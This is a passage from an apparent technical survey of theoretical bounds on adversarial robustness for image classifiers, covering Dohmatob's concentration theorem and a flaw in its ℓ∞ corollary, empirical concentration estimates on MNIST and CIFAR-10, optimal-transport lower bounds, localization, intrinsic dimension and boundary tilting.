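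An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.217 can raise the first pixel by at most that amount, and changing the other 783 pixels has no effect. The attack therefore works only on images whose first pixel is already above 2.109. These make up 1.75% of the class, so the robust accuracy is about 98%, far above the corollary's upper bound of 1%.

The mistake is in Appendix A of the preprint. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is at most √d times its ℓ∞ norm. From this, the preprint concludes that every image within an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from the error set is also within an ℓ∞ distance of ε, but the inequality only supports the reverse conclusion. For example, when √d = 28, changing one pixel by 1 gives a perturbation whose ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are both 1, whereas the corollary would require an ℓ∞ norm of at most 1/28.

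The corollary is correct for norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes and is at most √d times the ℓ2 norm. This justifies Dohmatob's limit for ℓ1 perturbations, which is √d times the critical value. The inequality in the appendix is reversed for ℓ1, but the conclusion drawn from it is true.

For ℓ∞, the proof supports only the original critical value, without the division, which is a much weaker result than the corollary. Every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε also has an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε, so an ℓ∞ attacker can do everything an ℓ2 attacker with the same budget can. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no ℓ∞ perturbation can exceed 1, and a limit above 1 is useless. At a 1% error rate, the corrected limit is above 1 for any class whose σ_k is above 0.33.

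Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved an ℓ∞ limit without a √d factor for Gaussian data. They also showed that, when the pixels are independent with equal variance, no error set of the same probability leaves more of the images robust than the set with the one-pixel boundary.

Their simulation contradicts the corollary. They drew 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions and searched for a half-space that contained at least 5% of the samples but had as few others as possible within an ℓ∞ distance of 1. On held-out samples, the average half-space they found contained 5.2% of the points, and 26.4% lay inside it or within that distance. A classifier that erred only in this half-space would have a robust accuracy of about 74%, whereas the corollary would allow a robust accuracy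 of less than 1 in 10¹⁴¹ with 5% errors and a budget of 1.

The main text of that paper cites Dohmatob's theorem without mentioning the conflict. Dohmatob repeated the corollary unchanged in his October 2019 talk, four months after the conference. The conference's page for the paper lists no correction.

### When dividing by √d is right

The division by √d is correct for classifiers that spread their weight over all the pixels. Prescott and colleagues give the exact distance to a flat boundary in any norm. If the squared weights add up to 1, the ℓ∞ distance is the ℓ2 distance divided by the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 for a classifier that uses only one pixel and √d for one that gives every pixel the same weight.

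The table shows the results of this formula for the same Gaussian class, with a 1% error rate and a budget of 0.217. Each classifier gives equal weight to the pixels it uses and ignores the rest.

| Pixels read | 1 | 16 | 196 | 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distance from the class average to the boundary | 2.33 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Robust accuracy | 98.2% | 92.8% | 23.8% | 0.01% |
| Limit in the corollary | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

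Even a classifier that uses a quarter of the pixels exceeds the corollary's limit, so the limit does not hold for every possible classifier. An experiment on a single network, such as Dohmatob's on MNIST, cannot show otherwise. The corollary may still describe many trained networks reasonably well, since Goodfellow and colleagues found that small changes to every pixel add up in them.

### A task where tiny ℓ∞ changes defeat every accurate classifier

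Dohmatob's paper opens with an artificial task from *There Is No Free Lunch in Adversarial Robustness* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 70% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the many other features is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a small mean, η for one class and −η for the other.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a classifier that averages them is right 99.87% of the time. If an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class, each feature's mean shifts from 0.03 to −0.03. The classifier's accuracy then drops to 0.13%.

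No other accurate classifier does much better on this task. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 example have the same distribution as those of a −1 example. Only the first feature differs, and each of its values is at most 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as likely for one class as for the other. So if a classifier labels 1% of unattacked −1 examples as +1, it can label at most 2.3% of the attacked +1 examples correctly.

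This proof depends on how close the classes are and does not use concentration. Dohmatob presents the result as a special case of his theorem, but the corrected ℓ∞ limit does not imply it. For a 1% error rate, that limit applies only to budgets of at least 3.03 per feature, about 50 times the 0.06 that is enough for this result.

### Spheres, cubes and image generators

Other published theorems contain a factor of 1/√d because the class is that narrow in every direction. *Adversarial Spheres* studied two classes spread evenly over two concentric spheres. A sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions satisfies T2 with σ_k of about 1/28, or 0.036. At a 1% error rate, the critical value is 0.108, and robust accuracy is at most 1% once the perturbation size reaches 0.217. Both figures are ℓ2 distances, so the mistake in the corollary does not affect them.

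Pixel values that are uniformly random between 0 and 1 also satisfy T2. Dohmatob obtains them by transforming Gaussian numbers with a function that multiplies distances by at most 0.40, and σ_k scales by the same factor. This gives σ_k = 0.40, although each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.29. For a classifier with a 1% error rate, robust accuracy is at most 1% at a perturbation size of 2.42. Two such images of 784 pixels are typically 11.4 apart, so nearly all of them are much closer to a misclassified image than to each other.

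*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator produces the images from Gaussian random numbers. If changing those numbers by a distance of 1 never changes the image by more than L, the images satisfy T2 with σ_k = L. The theorem then applies however complicated the generator is, but is informative only if L is small.

Their own result also covers perfect classifiers, because it counts any change of prediction as a success. Suppose ten labels each account for a tenth of the generated images. The isoperimetric inequality then implies that at least 88% of the images with a given label are within a distance L of an image with another label. A perfect classifier would be correct to change its prediction in all these cases, so a limit of this kind matters for security only if L is small enough for people to overlook the change to the image.

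Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, also counted changes of prediction. They assumed that the images of a class are spread over the whole cube of possible pixel values, and that the density of class i never exceeds a fixed number U_i. The classifier must assign less than half of the cube to the class. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate the theorem, the share of the class that is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different prediction is at least

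1 − U_i exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

For uniformly random images, U_i is 1, and at least 99.3% of them are within a distance of 1. If the class instead fills a cube with sides half as long, its volume in 784 dimensions is 1/2⁷⁸⁴ and U_i is about 10²³⁶. The formula then gives no useful bound until ε reaches 13.1, which is nearly the diagonal of the smaller cube.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended this theorem to targeted attacks. If the classifier assigns at least a tenth of the cube to the target label, forcing that label adds only about 0.86 to the distance, whatever the number of pixels.

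*The curse of concentration in robust learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses the more general assumption that the data are concentrated in the norm that limits the attacker. This means only that nearly all the probability lies close to any set that contains at least half of it. The paper uses the error-region definition of a successful attack, so its result, like Dohmatob's, does not apply to perfect classifiers.

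Dohmatob's talk also covered a different kind of limit, which Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) had proved without assuming either concentration or errors. Suppose two classes are equally common, and each image of one class is paired with an image of the other. In some pairs, an attacker could move both images to the same point. If such pairs make up 10% of the total in the pairing that has the most of them, every classifier has an error rate of at least 5% under attack. This limit depends on how close the classes are, as in the task with many weak features.

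### Classes that occupy a tiny part of the cube

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues depends heavily on whether a class fills much of the cube. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, meaning that nearly all of it fits into a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists.

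Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes for three sets of colour images: vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated pictures. For each class, they found the smallest box around the images, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary most independently. They wrote its volume as exp(−λd), so a larger λ means a smaller box. For the seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. It also rose with image size in the other two datasets.

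With λ = 0.80, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies only when the average squared change per pixel value is at least about λ/π = 0.25, equivalent to changing every value by half the pixel range. The attacks in the same paper typically needed an average squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001. The theorem would cover them only if λ were below about 0.0003.

The estimates of λ are probably too high. The researchers had only 300 original images of each kind of seed. The method needed more images than each image has pixel values, so they made 100 altered copies of each original. Copies of the same few hundred images are likely to fill a smaller box than new photographs would. But this error would have to be enormous to make the theorem useful here.

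Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that localization undermines concentration-based theorems in general, but localization does not contradict T2. If a class is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every direction, 30,000 of its images would fit into a box about 0.41 wide, which gives a λ of about 0.9, yet the class still satisfies T2 with σ_k = 0.05. A small volume therefore rules out the bounded-density assumption, but Dohmatob's theorem depends on how wide the class is and whether it has gaps.

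The same researchers attacked networks trained on each dataset at four resolutions. For the food photographs, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at every size. At 64 × 64 pixels, a root-mean-square change per value of at most 0.018 was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it classified correctly. At 400 × 400, at most 0.0075 was enough. The larger images were easier to attack when the change was measured per pixel, unlike the enlarged digits that Tanay and Griffin gave to a linear classifier.

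The ℓ2 length of the perturbation nevertheless rose, from about 2.0 to 5.2, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Dohmatob's theorem does not predict the fall in the perturbation's size per pixel. Enlarging an image 6.25 times along each side multiplies the distances between images by about 6.25, and σ_k should grow by a similar factor. The theorem's limit per pixel would then stay roughly the same, so something else must make these networks more fragile at high resolution.

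## Whether real image data fits the theorem

For a classifier with a 1% error rate, Dohmatob's theorem gives no limit on robustness until perturbations exceed about three times σ_k. How much the theorem matters for real images therefore depends on the size of σ_k. Dohmatob ran one experiment on simulated data and one on MNIST, but did not estimate σ_k for the digits. Other measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that the theorem's limits apply only to perturbations much larger than those that fool trained networks.

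### Dohmatob's two experiments

The simulated data contained only the weak Gaussian features from the task by Tsipras and colleagues, with means of η in one class and −η in the other. A network with two hidden layers learned to tell the classes apart. Its robust accuracy fell slowly as the ℓ∞ budget grew, then very fast once the budget passed the critical value from the ℓ∞ corollary. At twice that value, robust accuracy was below the network's original error rate, as the corollary predicts.

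The paper describes this experiment as having 1,000 features in the text but 10,000 in the graph's caption, which also sets η to 1. If η is the mean of each of 10,000 features, a classifier that adds them up would err less than once in 10²⁰⁰⁰ examples. No test set could measure an error rate that low, so η may have a different scale in the experiment.

The simulated task is also a favourable case for the corollary. Its features are independent and equally useful, so a good classifier spreads its weight evenly over them, which is the case where dividing by √d is correct.

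Dohmatob also trained a small convolutional network to 98% accuracy on MNIST and attacked it with increasing ℓ∞ budgets. The network's robust accuracy again declined slowly and then dropped sharply, ending at what he calls chance level. He took this as a sign that the theorem may apply more widely than he could prove, but said a more extensive study was needed to confirm it.

The shape of the MNIST curve is weak evidence for the theorem. If most images lie at similar distances from the decision boundary, robust accuracy will fall steeply around that distance, whatever the reason for it. The position of the drop could contradict the theorem, but the corollary puts the critical value at 0.1σ_k for a 2% error rate, so a drop at any budget would fit unless σ_k is known. The final accuracy is also not a close match, since chance level for ten digits is 10% and the corollary allows at most 2% at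 twice the critical value.

An ordinary network is also a poor choice for this test, because only a network that stayed accurate beyond the upper limit could contradict the theorem.

### A lower bound on σ for MNIST

Under the T2 inequality, σ_k must be at least as large as the class's standard deviation in every direction. Let z be an image's position along some direction, measured from the class average, and let s be the standard deviation of z. Multiplying each image's probability by 1 + tz, for very small t, slightly favours images on one side and moves the class average by ts². The Wasserstein distance between the original and reweighted distributions is at least ts². Their relative entropy is about t²s²/2, so T2 requires ts² ≤ σ_k × ts, and σ_k is therefore at least s.

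The covariance matrix of each digit's images would therefore give a lower bound. *Adversarial Spheres*, as cited by Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, describes a set that contains 1% of the MNIST digits and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the digits in the dataset. This result gives a rougher bound for MNIST as a whole.

Dohmatob's proof applies to the whole dataset as well as to a single class. If MNIST satisfies T2 with constant σ², the average distance to any set containing 1% of the digits is at most 4.29σ. A distance of 6.59 therefore requires σ to be at least 1.54. The inequality is loose, so σ is probably higher. For exactly Gaussian data, the same distance would require σ to be at least 2.83.

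With σ = 1.54, the critical value for a 1% error rate is 4.7. Szegedy and colleagues fooled their early MNIST network with perturbations that had an average length of about 1.6, about a third of the critical value. Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit that people saw with perturbations that had an average length of at most 5.1. Applied to the whole dataset, the theorem therefore sets no limit until perturbations are almost long enough to turn one digit into another.

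For a single digit, σ_k could be smaller, because part of the spread in the whole dataset comes from differences between digits. But it would have to be much smaller to explain the early network's fragility, since the theorem's limit on the average distance falls to 1.6 only if σ_k is 0.37.

A common variation in handwriting could push σ_k above 0.37. Suppose a tenth of all 7s have a crossbar of six white pixels where the other 7s are black. The standard deviation in the direction of that crossbar is then √(6 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.73, about twice 0.37.

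### Searching for the most isolated errors

Mahloujifar and colleagues measured concentration directly, without assuming T2. For a given error rate α and budget ε, they looked for a set that contains at least a share α of the images, with as few images as possible in the set or within distance ε of it. The concentration function is the smallest share of images that can lie in this combined region. If it equals 6%, no classifier with an error rate of at least α can have a robust accuracy above 94%. A classifier that erred only on the best set would reach 94%.

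Nobody can check every possible set, and a very complicated set might fit the sample without fitting new images. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore searched only simple families of sets. Each set they found gives an upper estimate of the concentration function, since a set outside those families might give a lower value.

For ℓ∞ budgets, they ranked the training images by their distance to the 50th nearest neighbour, grouped the most crowded ones into T clusters and drew a box around each cluster. They extended every box by ε on all sides and used everything outside the larger boxes as the error set. An attacker cannot move an image from an original box to the error set without exceeding the budget. For ℓ2 budgets, the error set was a union of T balls centred on training images.

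The estimate provably approaches the true value as the number of boxes and the number of images grow together. The proof assumes at least T⁴ images for T boxes, which is 10,000 for the 10 boxes used on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, but 2.56 million for the 40 boxes used on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the search did overfit. The error set and its surroundings contained 13.7% of the training images but 18.1% of the test images. The test figure is still a fair measurement of that set, though the search might have found a better one with more data.

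Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces. For Gaussian data and ℓ2 perturbations, they proved that the best error set is a half-space that cuts off one end of the data along the direction in which they vary most. Their search starts from the directions of greatest variation in the images. It raises the pixel weights in each direction to various powers, which can concentrate the weight on fewer pixels and so increase the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary. For each candidate direction, it places the boundary so that a share α of the training images lies beyond it.

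In a simulation with Gaussian data, where the true concentration is 25.95%, the estimate was 26.4% with half-spaces and 89.8% with boxes. About 1,000 samples were enough to bring the half-space estimate within one percentage point of the true value.

They then split each image dataset in half at random, searched one half and measured the result on the other, and repeated this five times. The table gives the average share of test images that lie in the error set or within the ℓ∞ budget of it.

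| Dataset and required share (α) | Budget (ε) | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.2 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.4 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 4/255 | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The concentration function cannot be lower than α, so the half-space results leave little room for improvement. With α = 5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its true value is between 5% and about 6.3%. Concentration therefore does not rule out a classifier with a 5% error rate and a robust accuracy of more than 93%.

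An example shows how a half-space can gain so few images. Suppose a classifier mislabels only the darkest 5% of photographs, and average brightness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 lowers average brightness by at most 0.031, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The error set contains 5% of photographs, and only another 2.6% are within reach of it.

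### The gap to trained networks

Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their sets with two adversarially trained networks from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and with the MNIST model from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They chose α to match each network's ordinary error rate. Each pair in the table gives the error rate without an attack, then the error rate under attack.

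| Dataset and budget | Trained network | Isolated error set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.2% → 10.7% | 1.4% → 8.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.0% → 20.0% | 1.1% → 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.7% → 53.0% | 14.2% → 29.2% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded from the first row that the MNIST network was close to the best possible robustness in the ℓ∞ norm. With half-spaces, the estimate at this budget fell to 1.8% for a required error rate of 1%, which overturned that conclusion. The gap has narrowed on CIFAR-10 but remains large. The leading network in Bunzel's 2026 survey has an error rate of 6.4% without an attack and 24.7% under attack at 8/255.

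On MNIST, unions of balls expanded less than half-spaces in the ℓ2 norm. A half-space containing 1.2% of the digits had 23.4% within a distance of 4.74, compared with 10.1% for a union of 20 balls containing 1.1%. This is another reason not to treat the digits as Gaussian, since on Gaussian data no set expands less than a half-space of the same probability.

On CIFAR-10, a union of five balls contained 5.1% of the images, and 6.6% lay in the union or within an ℓ2 distance of 0.98 of it. By the inequality in Dohmatob's proof, σ must therefore be at least 0.35 for the whole dataset. The critical value for a 5% error rate is then at least 0.86, which is above RobustBench's budget of 0.5.

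If the data were exactly Gaussian, the same measurement would require a σ of about 8. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality would then allow half the photographs to be at least 13 away from any error, which is 26 times the RobustBench budget. Photographs are not Gaussian, so this only roughly indicates how much the general inequality understates σ.

Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important reason existing classifiers are vulnerable on these datasets. Their results support this for the budgets they tested, but they do not show how to train a robust classifier. The half-space only describes where the errors could be, and building the corresponding classifier would require knowing the correct label of every image outside it, including the perturbed ones.

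### Errors on ambiguous images

No sensible training method may produce the most isolated error set. For example, it would be strange for a classifier to recognise every photograph except the darkest 5%, since many dark photographs show their subject clearly.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, make this objection with a mixture of two Gaussian classes. The best error set for ℓ2 perturbations is a half-space on the side of one class farthest from the other. The points there and their neighbours all have the same label, so even a simple classifier should get them right. Real errors are more likely near the boundary between the classes.

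The share of points near an error can depend heavily on where the errors are. Suppose both classes have standard deviation 1 in every direction and their averages are 6 apart. If the errors are the outermost 1% of points at one end, 24% of all points are errors or within a distance of 2 from one. The share rises to 32% if the classifier instead makes the more natural mistake of drawing the boundary slightly too far into one class, again causing errors on 1% of points.

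To describe where errors occur, Zhang and Evans define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of people who chose the assigned label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

Suppose a photograph has the label "cat", and 70% of people call it a cat while 25% call it a dog. Its label uncertainty is 1 − 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.55. The value is 0 if everyone agrees with the assigned label, 1 if another label is just as popular, and 2 if everyone agrees on a different label.

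Zhang and Evans took the shares from CIFAR-10H, in which several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. They found that images misclassified by leading networks had much higher label uncertainty than randomly chosen images. They then repeated the search for isolated error sets, accepting only sets whose average label uncertainty was at least γ, a value chosen to match the misclassified images. The resulting limits on robust accuracy were much lower than those from half-spaces alone, both for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 and for ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5.

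They infer that ambiguous images may explain more of the vulnerability of robustly trained networks than concentration does. However, γ comes from the same networks whose vulnerability they want to explain. The new limit applies to classifiers that make errors on similarly ambiguous images, so a different kind of classifier could exceed it. It is still more realistic than a limit that allows errors anywhere.

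Zhang and Evans also found that the accuracy of leading robust networks depended strongly on label uncertainty, both with and without attacks. They suggest letting a classifier decline to answer when an image is ambiguous. This would remove some errors without making it choose between labels people disagree on.

### The least possible error for a pair of classes

Limits based on concentration take a classifier's error rate as given. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) instead calculates the lowest error rate any classifier could have under attack.

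The calculation pairs the images of two equally common classes so that an attacker with budget ε can make as many pairs as possible indistinguishable. Let C be the share of pairs that remain more than 2ε apart, too far for the attacker to bring together. The lowest possible error rate is then exactly

(1 − C)/2.

This is an optimal transport problem because the goal is to match one distribution with another at the lowest total penalty. A pair's penalty is 1 if its images are too far apart for the attacker and 0 otherwise.

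Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to 3s and 7s from MNIST. They took 2,000 training images of each digit, computed all 4 million distances between the two groups and used a standard matching algorithm to find the best pairing. They did the same for two classes of CIFAR-10 and two of Fashion-MNIST.

The bound is zero until the budget reaches half the smallest distance between the two classes. The ℓ2 distance between two images is never smaller than their ℓ∞ distance, so Yang and colleagues' ℓ∞ distances imply that the bound is zero for ℓ2 budgets below 0.37 on MNIST and 0.106 on CIFAR-10. The actual thresholds are probably much higher, because two images that differ strongly in one pixel usually differ in many others.

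For ℓ∞ perturbations, the same figures give a bound of zero at the usual budgets of 0.3 and 8/255. Bhagoji and colleagues focused on ℓ2 perturbations because the pairs of classes they studied are well separated in the ℓ∞ norm.

They also adversarially trained a network on each pair of classes and attacked it with PGD. The network's error rate was above the theoretical minimum, and the gap grew with the ℓ2 budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Training no longer converged beyond a budget of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

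Adversarial training failed at a smaller ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10's photographs than on MNIST's digits, even though the photograph classes were better separated. Reducing every classifier to random guessing took a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. These results do not fit the idea that poor separation between classes causes the fragility.

The bound makes robustness look easier than it is because it gives the best result for a classifier tailored to the 4,000 sampled images. On average, that result is at least as good as the best one possible for all images of the two classes. A bound of zero on the sample therefore does not prove that a classifier could withstand the same attacks on new images.

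The optimal transport bound can be informative where Dohmatob's theorem is not. Suppose two Gaussian classes have standard deviation 1 in every direction and averages 10 apart. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the lowest possible error rate under ℓ2 perturbations of length ε is Φ(−(5 − ε)). This is about 3 in 10 million without an attack, 0.13% at ε = 2 and 50% at ε = 5. Dohmatob's critical value is 5.49 for the classifier that is most accurate without an attack, so his theorem gives no limit even at ε = 5, where no classifier can do better than guessing.

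### Why localized classes can be robust

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal et al., 2023) proves that robustness requires a localized class. This follows from the concentration of volume in the cube of all possible images. Suppose a classifier gives a label to at most half of the cube. By the isoperimetric inequality for uniformly random images, the images that keep that label under every ℓ2 perturbation of length ε fill at most Φ(−2.5ε) of the cube. This is 0.6% for ε = 1 and about 3 in 10¹⁴ for ε = 3. Such a class can be robust to these perturbations only if nearly all its images lie in that small volume. With ten labels, at most one can cover more than half of the cube, so at least nine classes must be localized to be robust.

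The classes must be far enough apart as well as localized. For example, two classes on thin parallel sheets 0.01 apart would each have almost no volume, but an attacker could move any image halfway to the other sheet with a perturbation of length 0.005.

Localized classes can satisfy T2 and still allow a robust classifier, because Dohmatob's limit depends on the error rate. Suppose two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.05 in every direction and averages 2 apart. A flat boundary halfway between the averages is 20 standard deviations from each, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 10⁸⁸. The critical value is 1.01, about the distance from each average to the boundary.

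A classifier that mislabels 1% of each of the same two classes is much more fragile. Its critical value is only 0.15, and its robust accuracy cannot exceed 1% at a budget of 0.30. Much greater robustness is possible on this data, but only for a classifier that avoids nearly all of those errors.

Greater localization can make a robust classifier possible, but training may not produce one. In the 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the classes were more localized at higher resolution, yet smaller changes per pixel were enough to fool the food-photograph network.

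## How unused image dimensions let smaller perturbations succeed

Dohmatob's natural noise level σ_k depends on the direction in which a class varies most. The fooling distance depends on how close the classifier's boundary is, and the boundary may be closest in a direction in which real images hardly vary. Training images then provide almost no information about how to classify images shifted that way. This is one explanation of why networks fail at perturbations far smaller than σ_k.

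### How many directions images vary in

The intrinsic dimension of a set of images is the number of independent directions in which they vary. If someone photographs a motionless scene while dimming a lamp, the photographs lie on a curve in image space with intrinsic dimension 1, however many pixels they have. Researchers call such a curve, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the data manifold.

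*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates this number from the distances between neighbouring images. On a q-dimensional manifold, the number of images within a short distance of a given image grows as that distance to the power q. Doubling the distance includes twice as many images on a curve (q = 1), four times as many on a sheet (q = 2) and about a thousand times as many when q = 10. When q is large, an image's nearest neighbours therefore all lie at nearly the same distance from it.

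The estimate uses the distances from each image to its k nearest neighbours. Suppose k is 3 and the distances are 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0. The logarithms of 6.0/5.0 and 6.0/5.5 are 0.182 and 0.087, which average 0.135, so the estimated dimension around this image is 1/0.135 = 7.4. For a whole dataset, Pope and colleagues average the logarithms over all images, then take the reciprocal of that average.

| Neighbours used (k) | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
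|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Using more neighbours makes the estimate steadier but biases it upwards. The method also assumes that images are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, which may not be true of photographs. To check the method, Pope and colleagues took an image generator controlled by 128 random numbers, fixed all but ten of them, and produced pictures of dogs. The estimates were close to 10.

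Other methods give different numbers. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, fitted a flat surface to each image's neighbours and got 38 dimensions for MNIST but only 9 for CIFAR-10, which reverses the order in the table. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, fitted one flat subspace to each dataset. The subspace needed 153 dimensions for MNIST and 216 for CIFAR-10 to hold 95% of the variance, since a curved manifold does not fit into a flat space of the same dimension. All these figures are still far below the 784 values in an MNIST image and the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

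Measurement noise changes every pixel independently, so real images vary slightly even in the remaining directions. The estimates miss this variation because it is tiny compared with the distance between neighbouring images.

Extra dimensions barely reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Pope and colleagues resized generated images to between 16 × 16 and 256 × 256 pixels while keeping the intrinsic dimension fixed, and the number of training images needed for a given test error hardly changed. A classifier's test accuracy therefore doesn't show how it responds to changes in the unused directions.

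### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin explain small adversarial perturbations by boundary tilting. Suppose all images lie on a horizontal line in a two-dimensional space, with one class at positions −3 to −1 and the other at 1 to 3. A vertical boundary through 0 separates the classes perfectly, and the nearest image on each side is at distance 1 from it.

If the boundary rotates about 0 by an angle θ, every image stays on the correct side until the boundary lies along the line, so accuracy remains 100%. But the distance from the image at position 1 to the boundary is cos θ, which shrinks towards zero as θ approaches 90°. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary moves the image only cos²θ along the line, and the rest of the movement is perpendicular to the line.

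| Angle of tilt (θ) | 0° | 45° | 60° | 80° | 89° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Movement along the line of images | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the images are spread evenly, each class has a standard deviation of 0.58 along the line, whatever the angle. At 89°, even the images at position 3 are only 0.05 from an error. The spread of the data does not reveal this fragility, because the perturbation points in a direction in which the data do not vary.

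The result is nearly the same when the images vary slightly off the line. In an example by Tanay and Griffin, the data are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other. Increasing the boundary's tilt from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the images but cuts the distance from a typical image to the boundary to about a sixth.

### Why a linear classifier tilts its boundary

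Tilting the decision boundary along a direction has no benefit if the images do not vary at all in that direction. If they vary slightly, a classifier can use that variation to fit training images that it would otherwise get wrong.

Tanay and Griffin demonstrated this with their task of telling apart images whose right half is black or white. A linear classifier trained on the original images has no small adversarial perturbations. They then added label noise by replacing 5% of the images with pure noise and keeping the labels. A support vector machine that was allowed some training errors tilted only 3° from the best direction, but one that had to fit every training image tilted 87°. The larger tilt reduced the average image's distance to the boundary to about a twentieth of what the best direction gives, and the adversarial perturbations became faint and looked like noise.

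They then trained support vector machines to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST at seven levels of regularisation, the setting that trades training errors for a wider margin. As a reference, they used the boundary halfway between the average 3 and the average 7, perpendicular to the line joining them. The trained boundary was tilted 4° from this reference with the strongest regularisation and 83° with the weakest. At 83°, if the trained boundary still passes close to the midpoint, the average digit is about an eighth as far from it as from the reference boundary.

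The error rate on test digits was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. With less regularisation, the training error approached zero while the test error rose. The weights also changed from a blurred 3 minus a blurred 7 to something like random noise, and came to depend more on directions in which the digits vary little. They did not depend on directions in which the digits do not vary at all, because there was nothing to fit there.

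Preparing the images in certain ways can tilt the boundary even when the classifier does well on test digits. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, which greatly magnifies directions that had little. After whitening, a classifier with a test error of 1.5% had adversarial perturbations about 10⁻¹⁸ long, because whitening had magnified rounding errors in directions that should have had no variance. Tanay and Griffin note that random changes would also disrupt this classifier, so it is a more extreme case than trained networks, which tolerate a good deal of noise.

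Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks have a curved version of the same tilting. They based this on the perturbations looking alike, which hints at a shared mechanism but doesn't establish it. Some of a network's fragility is present before training.

### Small perturbations in untrained networks

A network starts training with random weights. If each of a linear classifier's d initial weights is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, the weight vector has a length of about 1, and the weighted sum for an image x is typically about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the image's ℓ2 length. The boundary is where the sum is zero, so the fooling distance is also about ‖x‖/√d.

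A random classifier changes its answer when an image is perturbed by a distance equal to the image's root-mean-square pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, that distance is 0.5, about 55 times smaller than the photograph's own length of 27.7.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that random convolutional networks with two labels behave the same way. These networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, as most image classifiers of the past decade do. For any fixed input with values between -1 and 1, a single gradient step changes the label with at least 95% probability. The length of the step stays below a constant as the image gets larger, while the length of a typical image grows as √d, so the step becomes an ever smaller fraction of it.

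Daniely and Mehalel prove that the network's score is usually no larger than a constant, that the gradient is at least a certain size, and that the gradient hardly changes over the distance the attacker has to cover. The score therefore falls steadily along the step and passes zero. The hard part is showing that no filter layer magnifies its input too much, which they do by splitting the input into spatial frequencies and treating each separately.

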